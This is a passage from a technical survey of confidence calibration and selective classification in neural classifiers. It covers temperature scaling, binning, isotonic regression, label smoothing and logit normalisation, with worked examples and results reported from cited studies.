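$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}^{(T)}(x_i)$$

At test time the user divides the logits of every new input by the same $T^*$. The largest logit remains the largest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

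Suppose a two-class network gives its answer a logit 4 higher than the alternative on each of ten held-out inputs, and gets eight of them right. Its confidence is 0.982 on each input. At $T = 1$ the mean loss is 0.818, mostly because each of the two mistakes has a loss of 4.02. The mean loss reaches its minimum of 0.500 at $T = 2.89$, which lowers the confidence to 0.80.

With real data the confidences differ, and no single temperature can match all of them to their accuracies. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows what the fit achieves instead:

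$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{y_i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_k^{(T)}(x_i)\, z_k(x_i)$$

The left side is the average logit of the correct class. The right side is what that average would be if the labels followed the network's scaled probabilities. For an overconfident network the right side is too large, and raising $T$ shrinks it until the two sides are equal. Only this one average has to match, so the network may still be miscalibrated at particular confidence levels.

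Still, the method works well on many networks. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it cut the ECE of the overconfident 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Finding the temperature took about ten steps of a standard optimiser and a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse, especially when the network is already well calibrated. Guo and colleagues' network had an ECE of 0.85% on Reuters news articles, and scaling raised it slightly to 0.91%. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the Brier score, and scaling raised its ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.92% to 1.88%. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) reports a case where the initial error was larger.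 Scaling raised the ECE of a Vision Transformer with 10,450 classes from 6.27% to 8.92%.

### When a temperature changes the order

To see what a temperature does to the ranking, it helps to rewrite the confidence in terms of gaps. Let $d_j$ be the distance from the top logit down to the logit of class $j$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by its largest exponential gives

$$s_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

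Raising $T$ moves every exponential in the sum closer to 1, so the sum grows and the confidence falls. A temperature above 1 therefore lowers every confidence and a temperature below 1 raises every confidence, except when an input's logits are all equal, where it stays at $1/K$. No temperature can lower the confidence of the wrong answers while raising that of the right ones.

With two classes, the sum has one term, so setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which become 9.95 to 1, or a confidence of 0.909. Similarly, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.60 becomes 0.551. The 0.90 falls the most, by 0.15, but the order stays the same because a larger gap between the two logits always means a higher confidence. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change the AUROC in a two-class task, such as sorting scans into healthy and diseased.

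With three or more classes the order can change. Here are the confidences of two inputs, one with logits (20, 18, 0) and one with logits (3, 0, 0), at several temperatures:

| Temperature | Confidence for (20, 18, 0) | Confidence for (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| 1.44 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.691 |
| 100 | 0.357 | 0.340 |

The second input has the higher confidence when $T$ is below 1.44, and the first does above that. A selective classifier that answers only the more confident of the two would answer the second at $T = 1$ and the first at $T = 2$.

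The reason is that softmax confidence measures different things at different temperatures. At a low temperature the exponentials of large gaps all but vanish, and the sum is practically just the term for the runner-up. Confidence then ranks inputs by the gap between the first and second logits, which is 2 for the first input and 3 for the second. At a high temperature each exponential is close to $1 - d_j/T$, so every class contributes, and the confidence becomes approximately

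$$s_T(x) \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar{z}}{K\,T}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. Now the ranking follows the gap between the top logit and the average, which is 7.33 for the first input and 2 for the second. Mathematics alone can't settle which order is better. The first input is a close contest between two classes with the third ruled out, and the second is a modest lead over two equal rivals. Which kind of answer is more often right depends on the network and the data.

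Rabanser and Papernot give another example of a reversal, with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first has the higher confidence at $T = 1$ (0.576 against 0.512) and the lower one at $T = 3$ (0.411 against 0.428). They argue that such swaps must be very rare because the two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures, and only when the logits are finely tuned. This does not follow, because after a crossing the order stays reversed until the curves cross again, if they ever do. In the table above, every temperature over 1.44 gives the new order. A swap only requires the crossing to lie somewhere between 1 and the fitted temperature.

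With many classes, the reversals can also be large, as two invented inputs to a 1,000-class classifier show. For the first input, the top logit is 10 above all 999 others. For the second, it is 3 above the runner-up and 30 above the rest. At $T = 1$ their confidences are nearly equal, at 0.957 and 0.953. At $T = 2$ they are 0.129 and 0.817, because the 999 smaller terms in the first input's softmax denominator, which contributed little at $T = 1$, now dominate it. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained networks produce reversals like this.

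### Measured effects on separation

Zhu and colleagues measured AUROC before and after temperature scaling on two datasets of small photographs. They fitted $T$ twice, once on validation images, as a user would, and once on the test images, which no user could do in practice.

| Data and network | AUROC before scaling (%) | $T$ from validation images (%) | $T$ from test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
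| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 90.76 | 89.15 | 90.88 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.24 | 92.30 | 93.47 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 | 91.05 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 85.00 | 84.66 | 85.01 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.75 | 87.55 | 87.77 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.46 | 85.82 | 86.48 |

With a temperature fitted on validation images, the realistic choice, separation got worse in all six cases, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. With a temperature fitted on the test images, it improved in all six, but by at most 0.24 points. That gain is very small, given that the unscaled AUROC of the same kind of network differs by up to 0.75 points between two tables in the same paper. Oddly, the two temperatures give AUROCs that differ by as much as two points, even though validation and test images should be alike and the fitted temperatures should therefore be close.

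In two other experiments, temperature scaling also did little to improve the separation of easy from hard inputs. Rabanser and Papernot compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, using a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50, and averaging results over five training runs. Scaling lowered the ECE of all three networks but left their excess AURC largely unchanged. Joy and colleagues measured how well networks could reject their doubtful answers by the area under a rejection curve (higher is better). Temperature scaling lowered this area slightly in all four combinations of network and dataset. The clearest drop was for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, from 93.96 to 93.62, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.06.

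However, Rabanser and Papernot cite two studies that report small but real improvements in selective prediction after temperature scaling: Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), which covered 523 ImageNet classifiers, and Cattelan and Silva (2023).

These findings may be compatible, because the fitted temperatures could lie on opposite sides of 1. The CIFAR networks of Zhu and colleagues and of Joy and colleagues were mostly overconfident. Correcting this takes a temperature above 1, which moves the confidence ranking of inputs closer to a ranking by the gap between the top logit and the average logit. Le-Coz and colleagues, like Galil and colleagues, found that many ImageNet networks are underconfident. Those networks need a temperature below 1, which moves the ranking closer to one by the gap between the top two logits. If that second gap is the better guide to errors, scaling would make errors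 harder to detect in the CIFAR networks and easier to detect in the ImageNet networks. Testing this conjecture would require comparing each network's fitted temperature with its change in AUROC. The measured effects are small in both directions, so temperature scaling is a poor tool for finding mistakes.

### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Temperature scaling adjusts confidences using a fixed formula with one parameter, the temperature. Isotonic regression and histogram binning are more flexible because they set the new confidences based on how often the classifier's answers were right.

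Isotonic regression fits a step function from old confidence to new confidence. The function must never decrease, and it is chosen to minimise the squared error on held-out answers. Suppose four held-out answers have confidences 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the one at 0.7 is wrong. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the outcomes in order are 1, 0, 1, 1. The fit cannot go down from 1 to 0, so it merges the first two answers and gives both their average, 0.5. The other two get 1. The method never puts a less confident answer above a more confident one, but it creates ties, which discard part of the ranking.

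Tying answers can raise AUROC as well as lower it. In the original order of these four answers, the wrong one at 0.7 ranked above the right one at 0.6, and the AUROC was 67%. Merging tied the two and raised the AUROC to 83%. On new data, answers with different original scores may differ in how often they are right, and merging them then adds grouping loss.

Histogram binning, a cruder method, divides the range of confidences into bins and replaces each confidence with the share of held-out answers in its bin that were right. If 84% of the answers between 0.9 and 1 were right, then 0.91 and 0.999 both become 0.84. Many networks put most of their answers in the top bin. If that bin holds 60% of the inputs and the user wants to answer only the safest 30%, the user can't choose among them using the new confidences. Binning can also reverse the order of whole bins, because a higher bin can have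 a lower accuracy on the held-out data.

Rabanser and Papernot at one point say that isotonic regression and histogram binning preserve the order and therefore cannot affect selective classification. This is incorrect because neither method fits a strictly increasing function, which would preserve the order. A few paragraphs later, they correctly warn that binning destroys the order within each bin and makes selection among tied answers effectively random.

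Taken to the extreme, histogram binning with a single bin turns any classifier into scorer P, which is calibrated but separates nothing.

### One scale per class

Vector scaling rescales each class's logit with its own multiplier $w_k$ and offset $b_k$, so $z_k$ becomes $w_k z_k + b_k$. In matrix scaling, each new logit can depend on all the old ones. Le-Coz and colleagues describe Dirichlet scaling as matrix scaling with a penalty on large coefficients.

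All three can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one photograph has logits (3, 0, 0) for cat, dog and fox, and another has (0, 3, 0). Both predictions have a confidence of 0.909. If vector scaling halves only the cat logit, the first confidence drops to 0.691 and the second doesn't change. This helps if the network is too confident about cats. Halving the cat logit can also change the prediction. For example, logits of (3, 2, 0) become (1.5, 2, 0), so the network predicts dog instead of cat.

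Vector and matrix scaling need more data because they have more parameters to fit. For 1,000 classes, vector scaling has 2,000 parameters and matrix scaling has about a million. Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling raised the ECE of their CIFAR-100 ResNet to 25.49% and did not converge on ImageNet. Vector scaling did about as well as temperature scaling on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, with an ECE of 1.32%, but the fitted multipliers were nearly all the same, so it was in effect using a single temperature. Guo and colleagues concluded from this that the miscalibration of their networks was a low-dimensional problem.

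Le-Coz and colleagues found the same weakness with newer networks. Vector and Dirichlet scaling fitted the noise in the ImageNet calibration set. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the Dirichlet fit diverged and ECE rose from 1.96% to 32.03%. A penalty that pulls the multipliers towards 1 reduced overfitting in vector scaling. According to Rabanser and Papernot, who cite the same work, vector scaling, Dirichlet scaling and histogram binning consistently lowered AUROC.

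### Calibrating the answer instead of every class

How a calibration method handles many classes can matter more than which method is used. Histogram binning and isotonic regression were first developed for two classes. The usual extension, one-versus-all, fits a separate calibrator for each class. With a thousand classes and 25,000 calibration images, each calibrator has only 25 images of its own class. The calibrators also adjust each class probability independently, so the predicted class can change. Le-Coz and colleagues found that one-versus-all calibration often lowered accuracy.

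Top-versus-all replaces the thousand questions with one, whether the network's answer is right, and fits a single calibrator to the softmax confidence alone. For a network with 80% accuracy, the same 25,000 images now supply 20,000 right answers and 5,000 wrong ones. The calibrator adjusts only the confidence, so it can no longer change the answer. The table gives ECE on ImageNet in per cent, averaged over several networks of each family.

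| Networks | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic, one-versus-all | Isotonic, top-versus-all | Binning, one-versus-all | Binning, top-versus-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 15.26 | 2.65 | 3.05 | 0.79 | 7.49 | 0.55 |
| ConvNeXt | 16.46 | 3.67 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 5.13 | 0.52 |
| ViT | 4.40 | 4.09 | 3.60 | 0.77 | 6.59 | 0.52 |

Guo and colleagues had found temperature scaling better than binning and isotonic regression on most image tasks. These figures suggest that the one-versus-all extension largely caused that difference. They also show that a single temperature barely improved the calibration of the Vision Transformers, so miscalibration in newer networks is not always as simple as it was in 2017.

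Temperature scaling also benefits from the change, but less. When the answer is wrong, reducing the ordinary loss raises the probability of the correct class and lowers the confidence only as a side effect. The top-versus-all loss penalises confidence in wrong answers directly, because it is $-\log s$ for a right answer with confidence $s$ and $-\log(1-s)$ for a wrong one. It reduced the ECE after temperature scaling from 2.65% to 1.89% for the ResNets and from 4.09% to 2.96% for the Vision Transformers.

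Binning has the lowest ECE in every row, but ECE does not measure the ties that binning creates. Le-Coz and colleagues therefore recommend histogram binning for obtaining accurate probabilities, and temperature scaling or isotonic regression for ranking answers in selective classification.

### A temperature for each input

All these methods assign the same confidence to two inputs with identical logits, even if the network's internal features differ. Joy and colleagues try to improve on this by predicting a separate temperature for each input. They object that ordinary temperature scaling lowers the confidence of right and wrong answers together when only some are too confident.

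The temperature that minimises the loss on a single labelled example depends on whether the classifier is right. If it is right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1. If it is wrong, a high temperature is better because it takes probability away from the wrong class. The best temperature can still be finite in this case. With logits of 3, 2 and 0, and the second class correct, it is 4.33. A small network can therefore learn from held-out examples to output low temperatures for inputs that resemble those the classifier got right and high temperatures for inputs that resemble those it got wrong.

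The input to this small network comes from the classifier's features, the activations just before the logits. A variational autoencoder compresses these features into a few numbers and models how those numbers are distributed, with one bell-shaped cluster for each class. Joy and colleagues noticed that misclassified images tend to lie far from the centre of their cluster. For a new image, they compute how likely its compressed features are under each cluster, and the small network turns these likelihoods into a temperature. The classifier stays fixed, and training the extra parts takes less than a minute on most of their datasets.

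The temperature is not learned together with the classifier, because the classifier makes very few mistakes on its training examples. With so few mistakes to learn from, the predicted temperature would shrink for every input, and the network would become confident about everything. Held-out data helps, but mistakes are scarce there too, since a network with 95% accuracy makes only 250 mistakes on 5,000 held-out images.

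Using a separate temperature for each image improved calibration. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE was 5.76% without scaling, 3.76% with one temperature for all images and 2.95% with a temperature for each image. For a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, the figures were 8.92%, 7.64% and 4.51%. The evidence for better separation of easy from hard inputs is much weaker. Compared with no scaling, per-image temperatures raised the ResNet-50's rejection score from 93.96 to 94.03 on CIFAR-100 and from 79.84 to 81.26 on Tiny-ImageNet. Joy and colleagues call this a significant advantage, but both gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the unscaled score, which on Tiny-ImageNet was 2.10 points, compared with a gain of 1.42.

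The gains in separation are limited because a method can raise the temperature on wrong answers only if it can already detect them. For example, selective scaling, the simplest method of this kind, uses one temperature for answers that a separate detector flags as probably wrong and another for the rest.

Suppose a two-class network gives 100 answers, all with a logit gap of 2 and so a confidence of 0.881, and 80 of them are right. A single temperature of 1.44 lowers every confidence to 0.80, which makes calibration perfect but leaves the AUROC at 50%. A detector then flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers and, by mistake, 20 of the 80 right ones. Of the 35 flagged answers, 57.1% are right, and the best temperature for them is 6.95. Of the other 65, 92.3% are right, and the best temperature is 0.80. Using a separate temperature for each group keeps calibration perfect on these data and raises the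 AUROC to 75%.

But the flags alone, used as a two-level score without temperatures, also have an AUROC of 75%. The temperatures only convert the flags into well-calibrated confidences. If the detector flagged answers at random, about 80% of the answers in each group would be right, both temperatures would be about 1.44, and the AUROC would go back to 50%. In a real network the logits already separate right from wrong answers to some extent, so the temperature has to add information that the softmax confidence lacks to improve the AUROC. So do logit normalisation, which divides each input's logits by their own length, and the local corrections of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar.

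Joy and colleagues' measurements show how such a detector can fall short. On CIFAR-10, wrong answers got higher temperatures than right ones, and animals generally got higher temperatures than vehicles and other objects, which are easier to classify. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar but harder photographs, temperatures rose for right and wrong answers alike. The extra network detected that the images were harder as a group, which is enough to lower average confidence, but its temperatures no longer separated the wrong answers from the right ones.

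## Label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers a network's confidence during training by changing the targets it learns, whereas temperature scaling lowers confidence after training. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the technique in 2016 to make the Inception image classifier more accurate, and it is now a routine part of training.

Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability that hard labels put on the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the target for class $k$ becomes

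$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the correct class has a target of 0.9001 and every other class has a target of 0.0001. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. When $\alpha$ is zero, this is the ordinary negative log-likelihood.

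With hard labels, a network can keep lowering its loss on examples it already gets right by raising its confidence. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. In the example above, this happens when the correct class's logit is ln(0.9001/0.0001) = 9.1 above each of the others, and any wider gap raises the loss.

### Better calibration and tighter clusters

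Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (*When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, 2019) found that label smoothing can improve calibration nearly as much as temperature scaling. The table gives their ECE results in per cent, with $\alpha = 0.05$ for CIFAR-100 and $\alpha = 0.1$ for the other two tasks.

| Task and network | Hard labels | Hard labels, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
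| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Label smoothing hardly changed accuracy on the two image tasks. It improved the translation model's translations but worsened its negative log-likelihood, and no temperature made up the difference. Since the two translation models had almost the same ECE after temperature scaling, the smoothed one must have been worse in some way that ECE does not measure. It may have separated easy inputs from hard ones less well, or assigned worse probabilities to words other than the top one.

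Müller and colleagues also examined the activations in the penultimate layer. The weights that produce a class's logit serve as a template for that class, and the logit is high when the activations are close to the template. The researchers drew a plane through the templates of three classes and projected the activations for images of those classes onto it. Each class formed a broad cluster with hard labels, but with label smoothing the training images formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle, because the smoothed target puts every image at the same distance from all the wrong classes.

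Tight clusters contain less information about individual images. With hard labels, images in the plane for toy poodle, miniature poodle and tench (a fish) occupied a continuous range of positions between the poodles and the fish, so a poodle's position reflected how much it looked like a tench. Label smoothing nearly erased this information.

The researchers confirmed the loss by training small student networks on the probabilities of larger teachers. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

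The clusters spread out again on validation images, with some images moving towards the middle of the triangle, so the network still gave a range of confidences. Müller and colleagues did not measure how well those confidences separated right answers from wrong ones. Singh and colleagues later measured this and found that label smoothing made the separation worse, as did Zhu and colleagues in convolutional networks.

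### Lower confidence is not enough to explain the damage

Label smoothing lowers confidence, but that alone should not harm the ranking. Let $q_k$ be the true probability that an input belongs to class $k$. Averaged over the possible labels, the smoothed target is $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$. A network that learned this target perfectly would have a confidence of

$$(1-\alpha)\,q_{\max} + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

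where $q_{\max}$ is the largest of the true probabilities. This is a straight line with a positive slope. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.855 and a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.540. The two are closer together but in the same order, so AUROC and AURC stay the same.

So the damage must come from inputs whose targets the network has not learned well. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) explains this damage by showing how label smoothing changes the training of each logit.

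### The extra push on the largest logit

Training adjusts the weights to move each logit against its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient is the network's probability minus the target. With hard labels, averaged over the possible labels, it is $p_k - q_k$. With label smoothing it is $p_k - (1-\alpha)q_k - \alpha/K$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the part that label smoothing adds:

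$$\alpha\, q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

A positive value pushes the logit down. The largest logit belongs to the class that the network predicts, whose true probability is $1 - P_{\text{error}}$, where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the chance that this answer is wrong. The extra push on the largest logit is therefore

$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, this is 0.0949 for an answer with a 5% chance of being wrong and 0.0499 for one with a 50% chance. For an answer that is certainly wrong, it is −0.0001, a tiny upward push. Label smoothing thus pushes down hardest on the answers most likely to be right, even though these should keep a high confidence.

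The network's probability $p_k$ has cancelled out, so two inputs with the same confidence can get different pushes. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.90 on two inputs, and its answer has a 95% chance of being right on the first and a 50% chance on the second. With hard labels, the gradients on the largest logit are −0.05 and 0.40, so training correctly raises the first confidence and lowers the second. With label smoothing, the gradients are 0.0449 and 0.4499, so training lowers both. It still lowers the second more, but the difference between the gradients shrinks by one tenth, from 0.45 to 0.405.

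Label smoothing therefore weakens the force that separates the two inputs but does not reverse it. A network with enough capacity, data and training time would still order them correctly, which agrees with the straight line above. In a network that stops short of this, the weaker force can leave right and wrong answers less separated. The derivation gives the direction of the damage but not its size. It also concerns training examples, most of which a large network classifies correctly by the end of training, so experiments are needed to test whether the effect carries over to new inputs.

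If label smoothing pushes down the largest logit more on right answers, then among new images with the same softmax confidence, wrong answers should have larger top logits. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so a top logit of 14 gives the same confidence as a top logit of 10 if every other logit is also 4 higher. Xia and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing on ImageNet. With hard labels, right and wrong answers had similar top logits at any given confidence. A small Vision Transformer and a segmentation network showed the same contrast less clearly.

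### Experiments that varied only alpha

Earlier comparisons of published networks could not isolate the effect of label smoothing, because the training recipes also differed in other ways. Xia and colleagues trained their own networks from scratch and changed only $\alpha$ between runs. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer, ViT-S, using only random cropping and flipping to augment the images. They avoided augmentations that blend two images because these also soften the labels. Their third network classified every pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset.

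In all three cases, label smoothing made selective classification worse, and a larger $\alpha$ made it worse still. The smoothed networks had slightly lower error rates when they answered every input, but as coverage fell, the networks trained on hard labels made fewer errors on the answers they accepted. With errors limited to 1% of accepted answers on ImageNet, every smoothed network had a coverage close to zero, because some of its most confident answers were wrong.

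In one street scene, for example, both segmentation networks classified part of a pavement as road. The network trained on hard labels ranked those pixels as uncertain, but the one trained with label smoothing ranked them among its most confident. A car that slowed down for uncertain regions would have done so only with the first network.

If the explanation is right, the damage should be greatest on inputs that the network has learned badly. To test this, Xia and colleagues mixed their 40,000 ImageNet test photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then accepted the 10% of images with the most confident predictions. The networks had never trained on the sketches.

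| Network | $\alpha$ | Photographs accepted | Error rate among them (%) | Sketches accepted | Error rate among them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 7,940 | 1.2 | 1,148 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3 | 1,666 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3 | 2,280 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8 | 2,362 | 27.4 |
| ViT-S | 0 | 8,529 | 1.1 | 559 | 6.3 |
| ViT-S | 0.1 | 8,229 | 1.9 | 859 | 11.9 |
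| ViT-S | 0.2 | 7,927 | 2.5 | 1,161 | 13.9 |
| ViT-S | 0.3 | 7,618 | 3.3 | 1,470 | 20.0 |

The ResNet-50 accepted twice as many sketches at $\alpha = 0.3$ as with hard labels, and its errors on accepted sketches rose from 74 to 647. Its selection also got worse on the photographs, which are ordinary in-distribution inputs. It accepted the most confident 20% of them with hard labels and only the most confident 17% at $\alpha = 0.3$, yet the error rate on accepted photographs tripled.

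In smaller experiments, label smoothing also worsened selective classification for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, small networks on two sets of customer records, and a text model on film reviews. The customer-record and film-review tasks had only two classes, and the researchers used $\alpha = 0.6$ for them, which makes the targets 0.7 and 0.3. The effect was weaker on the customer records. Xia and colleagues suspect that simpler data leave fewer badly learned inputs, although the networks also made so few errors there that the curves were noisy.

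Xia and colleagues could not test whether a negative $\alpha$ reverses the damage, because training was too unstable when they tried to reproduce a published version of the idea. With $\alpha = -0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target is 1.0999 for the correct class and −0.0001 for each of the others. No softmax output can match these targets, so the network can keep lowering its loss without limit by driving down the logits of the wrong classes.

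Their results may also explain why some very accurate ImageNet classifiers in Galil and colleagues' survey had confidence scores that were surprisingly bad at identifying mistakes. Xia and colleagues checked the training code of several of these models and found label smoothing in EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, among others. Label smoothing may also have contributed to the underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues measured in ConvNeXt. Xia and colleagues found no sign of label smoothing in the original papers or code for a group of Vision Transformers whose confidence scores identified mistakes very well. The survey had listed these models as trained with label smoothing, which could have made them a counterexample.

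### Logit normalisation

Retraining a large network on hard labels takes a lot of compute, and a user who downloads a trained network may not be able to do it. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) proposed a post-hoc method that changes only how the user computes confidence from the logits.

First, the user subtracts the average logit $\bar{z}$ from every logit of the input. The next step is to measure the overall size of the centred logits with a $p$-norm, which raises their absolute values to the power $p$, adds them up and takes the $p$-th root. The confidence score is the largest centred logit divided by this size:

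$$g(x) = \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar{z}}{\Bigl( \sum_{k=1}^{K} |z_k - \bar{z}|^p \Bigr)^{1/p}}$$

The user chooses $p$ by trying a few whole numbers on labelled held-out examples and keeping the one with the lowest AURC. If none beats softmax confidence, the user uses that instead. Like temperature scaling, this method never changes the network's answers. The score is not a probability, so a user who needs one still has to calibrate the score, for example with isotonic regression.

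Here are two invented inputs to a 1,000-class network, scored with $p = 5$:

| Two largest logits (the other 998 are 0) | Softmax confidence | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 0.847 | 0.945 |
| 14 and 12 | 0.880 | 0.927 |

The top two logits are 10 and 8 for the first input and 14 and 12 for the second, so the gap is 2 for both. Softmax confidence depends on the differences between logits, and it ranks the second input higher only because that input's top logits are further above the other 998. Logit normalisation ranks the first input higher because the normalised score depends on ratios, and 8 is a smaller fraction of 10 than 12 is of 14.

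At the same softmax confidence, a smoothed network's wrong answers tend to have larger top logits than its right ones. Logit normalisation corrects for this by giving inputs with larger top logits a lower score. With it, Xia and colleagues' smoothed networks became nearly as good at selective classification as networks trained on hard labels, and they kept their lower error rate at full coverage. Normalisation also lowered the smoothed network's confidence in the mislabelled pavement. In another street scene, though, a large misclassified area was among the most confident regions both with and without normalisation.

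In networks trained on hard labels, right and wrong answers with the same confidence have similar top logits. Lowering the score of inputs with large top logits therefore lowers the scores of right and wrong answers by similar amounts and hardly changes how well the score separates them. Xia and colleagues saw almost no improvement from this adjustment in these networks.

They support this explanation with a theorem that adding the same positive constant to a set of positive logits lowers the normalised score but does not change the softmax probabilities. The theorem does not quite fit the method, because subtracting the average cancels any constant that all the logits share. The explanation needs the case in the table, where only the top few logits are higher. Xia and colleagues discuss this case in an appendix, and their measurements support it. Among images with similar softmax confidence,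 the normalised score fell as the top logit rose.

### Which networks benefit

Cattelan and Silva tested their method on 84 trained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned it on 5,000 images, tested it on the other 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits. To compare networks with different accuracies, they divided each network's excess AURC by the excess AURC of a random ranking, so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. By this measure, scorer Q would get 0 and scorer P 1.

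They report detailed results for EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the worst AUROC in Galil and colleagues' survey, and for VGG16, an older, less accurate network whose softmax confidence already works well.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax, temperature fitted to the loss | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax, temperature chosen for lowest AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
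| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, logit normalisation raised the AUROC from 77% to 87%. With softmax confidence, no threshold could bring this network's error rate below 5%. With logit normalisation, it could classify 55% of the images with an error rate of 2%. For VGG16, no other method beat softmax confidence, and logit normalisation made the ranking worse.

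Of the 84 networks, 58 improved by a worthwhile amount. After the correction, a network's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy, so the apparent trade-off between accuracy and error detection disappeared. Tuning on fewer than 500 labelled images was enough for nearly the full benefit. Using $p = 5$ for every network worked almost as well as choosing $p$ separately for each.

The table is also relevant to the conjecture that a temperature below 1 helps some ImageNet networks because it ranks inputs by the gap between the top two logits. The best temperatures for AURC were generally below 1, and for EfficientNet-V2-XL, ranking by the gap alone worked about as well as using the best temperature. But for VGG16, ranking by the gap worked less well than ranking by softmax confidence, so a low temperature is not always an improvement.

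Cattelan and Silva found that networks with moderate confidences had the most to gain from logit normalisation, while those with very high confidences tended to rank their errors well already. This contradicted their initial expectation that normalisation worked by correcting overconfidence. They propose that the moderately confident networks give too much probability to very unlikely classes. In one EfficientNet's softmax denominator, the terms for the classes ranked 100th and lower added up to twice the term for the second-ranked class. Logit normalisation reduced their sum to about 2% of that class's term. They suggest label smoothing as a possible cause, which is plausible because its targets give every wrong class some probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the wrong classes together get 0.0999.

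Xia and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it does not show how right and wrong answers differ, as their measurements of the top logit do, but the two explanations are compatible. If the total for unlikely classes varies between inputs for reasons unrelated to correctness, it adds noise to the ranking. Logit normalisation would then remove that noise and also undo the uneven push. Neither study measures how much each effect contributes.

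Normalising the logits improved ranking, but when Cattelan and Silva converted the normalised logits back into softmax probabilities, calibration did not improve much and sometimes got worse. Temperature scaling fitted to the loss gave the best calibration but only small gains in ranking.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, change the smoothing itself. They show that label smoothing adds a penalty to the ordinary loss equal to $\alpha$ times the difference between the correct class's logit and the average logit. When the network is right, this penalises the largest logit, as intended. When it is wrong, it pushes down the correct class's logit, which is already too low. Their alternative, Max Suppression, always penalises the largest logit:

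$$\alpha \left( z_{\text{top}} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k \right)$$

The extra push on the largest logit is now $\alpha - \alpha/K$ for every input, whether or not the answer is right. For the two inputs with confidence 0.90, the gradients become 0.0499 and 0.4999. They differ by 0.45, the same as with hard labels, so this penalty lowers confidence without reducing the gradient difference that separates the two inputs.

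In theory, then, Max Suppression should damage the ranking less than label smoothing. Zhou and colleagues compared the parts of the penalty by their effect on accuracy, which does not test this prediction. A small transformer on ImageNet reached 74.21% accuracy with hard labels, 75.91% with label smoothing and 76.12% with Max Suppression. Using only the part of the smoothing penalty that acts on wrong answers lowered accuracy to 73.63%.

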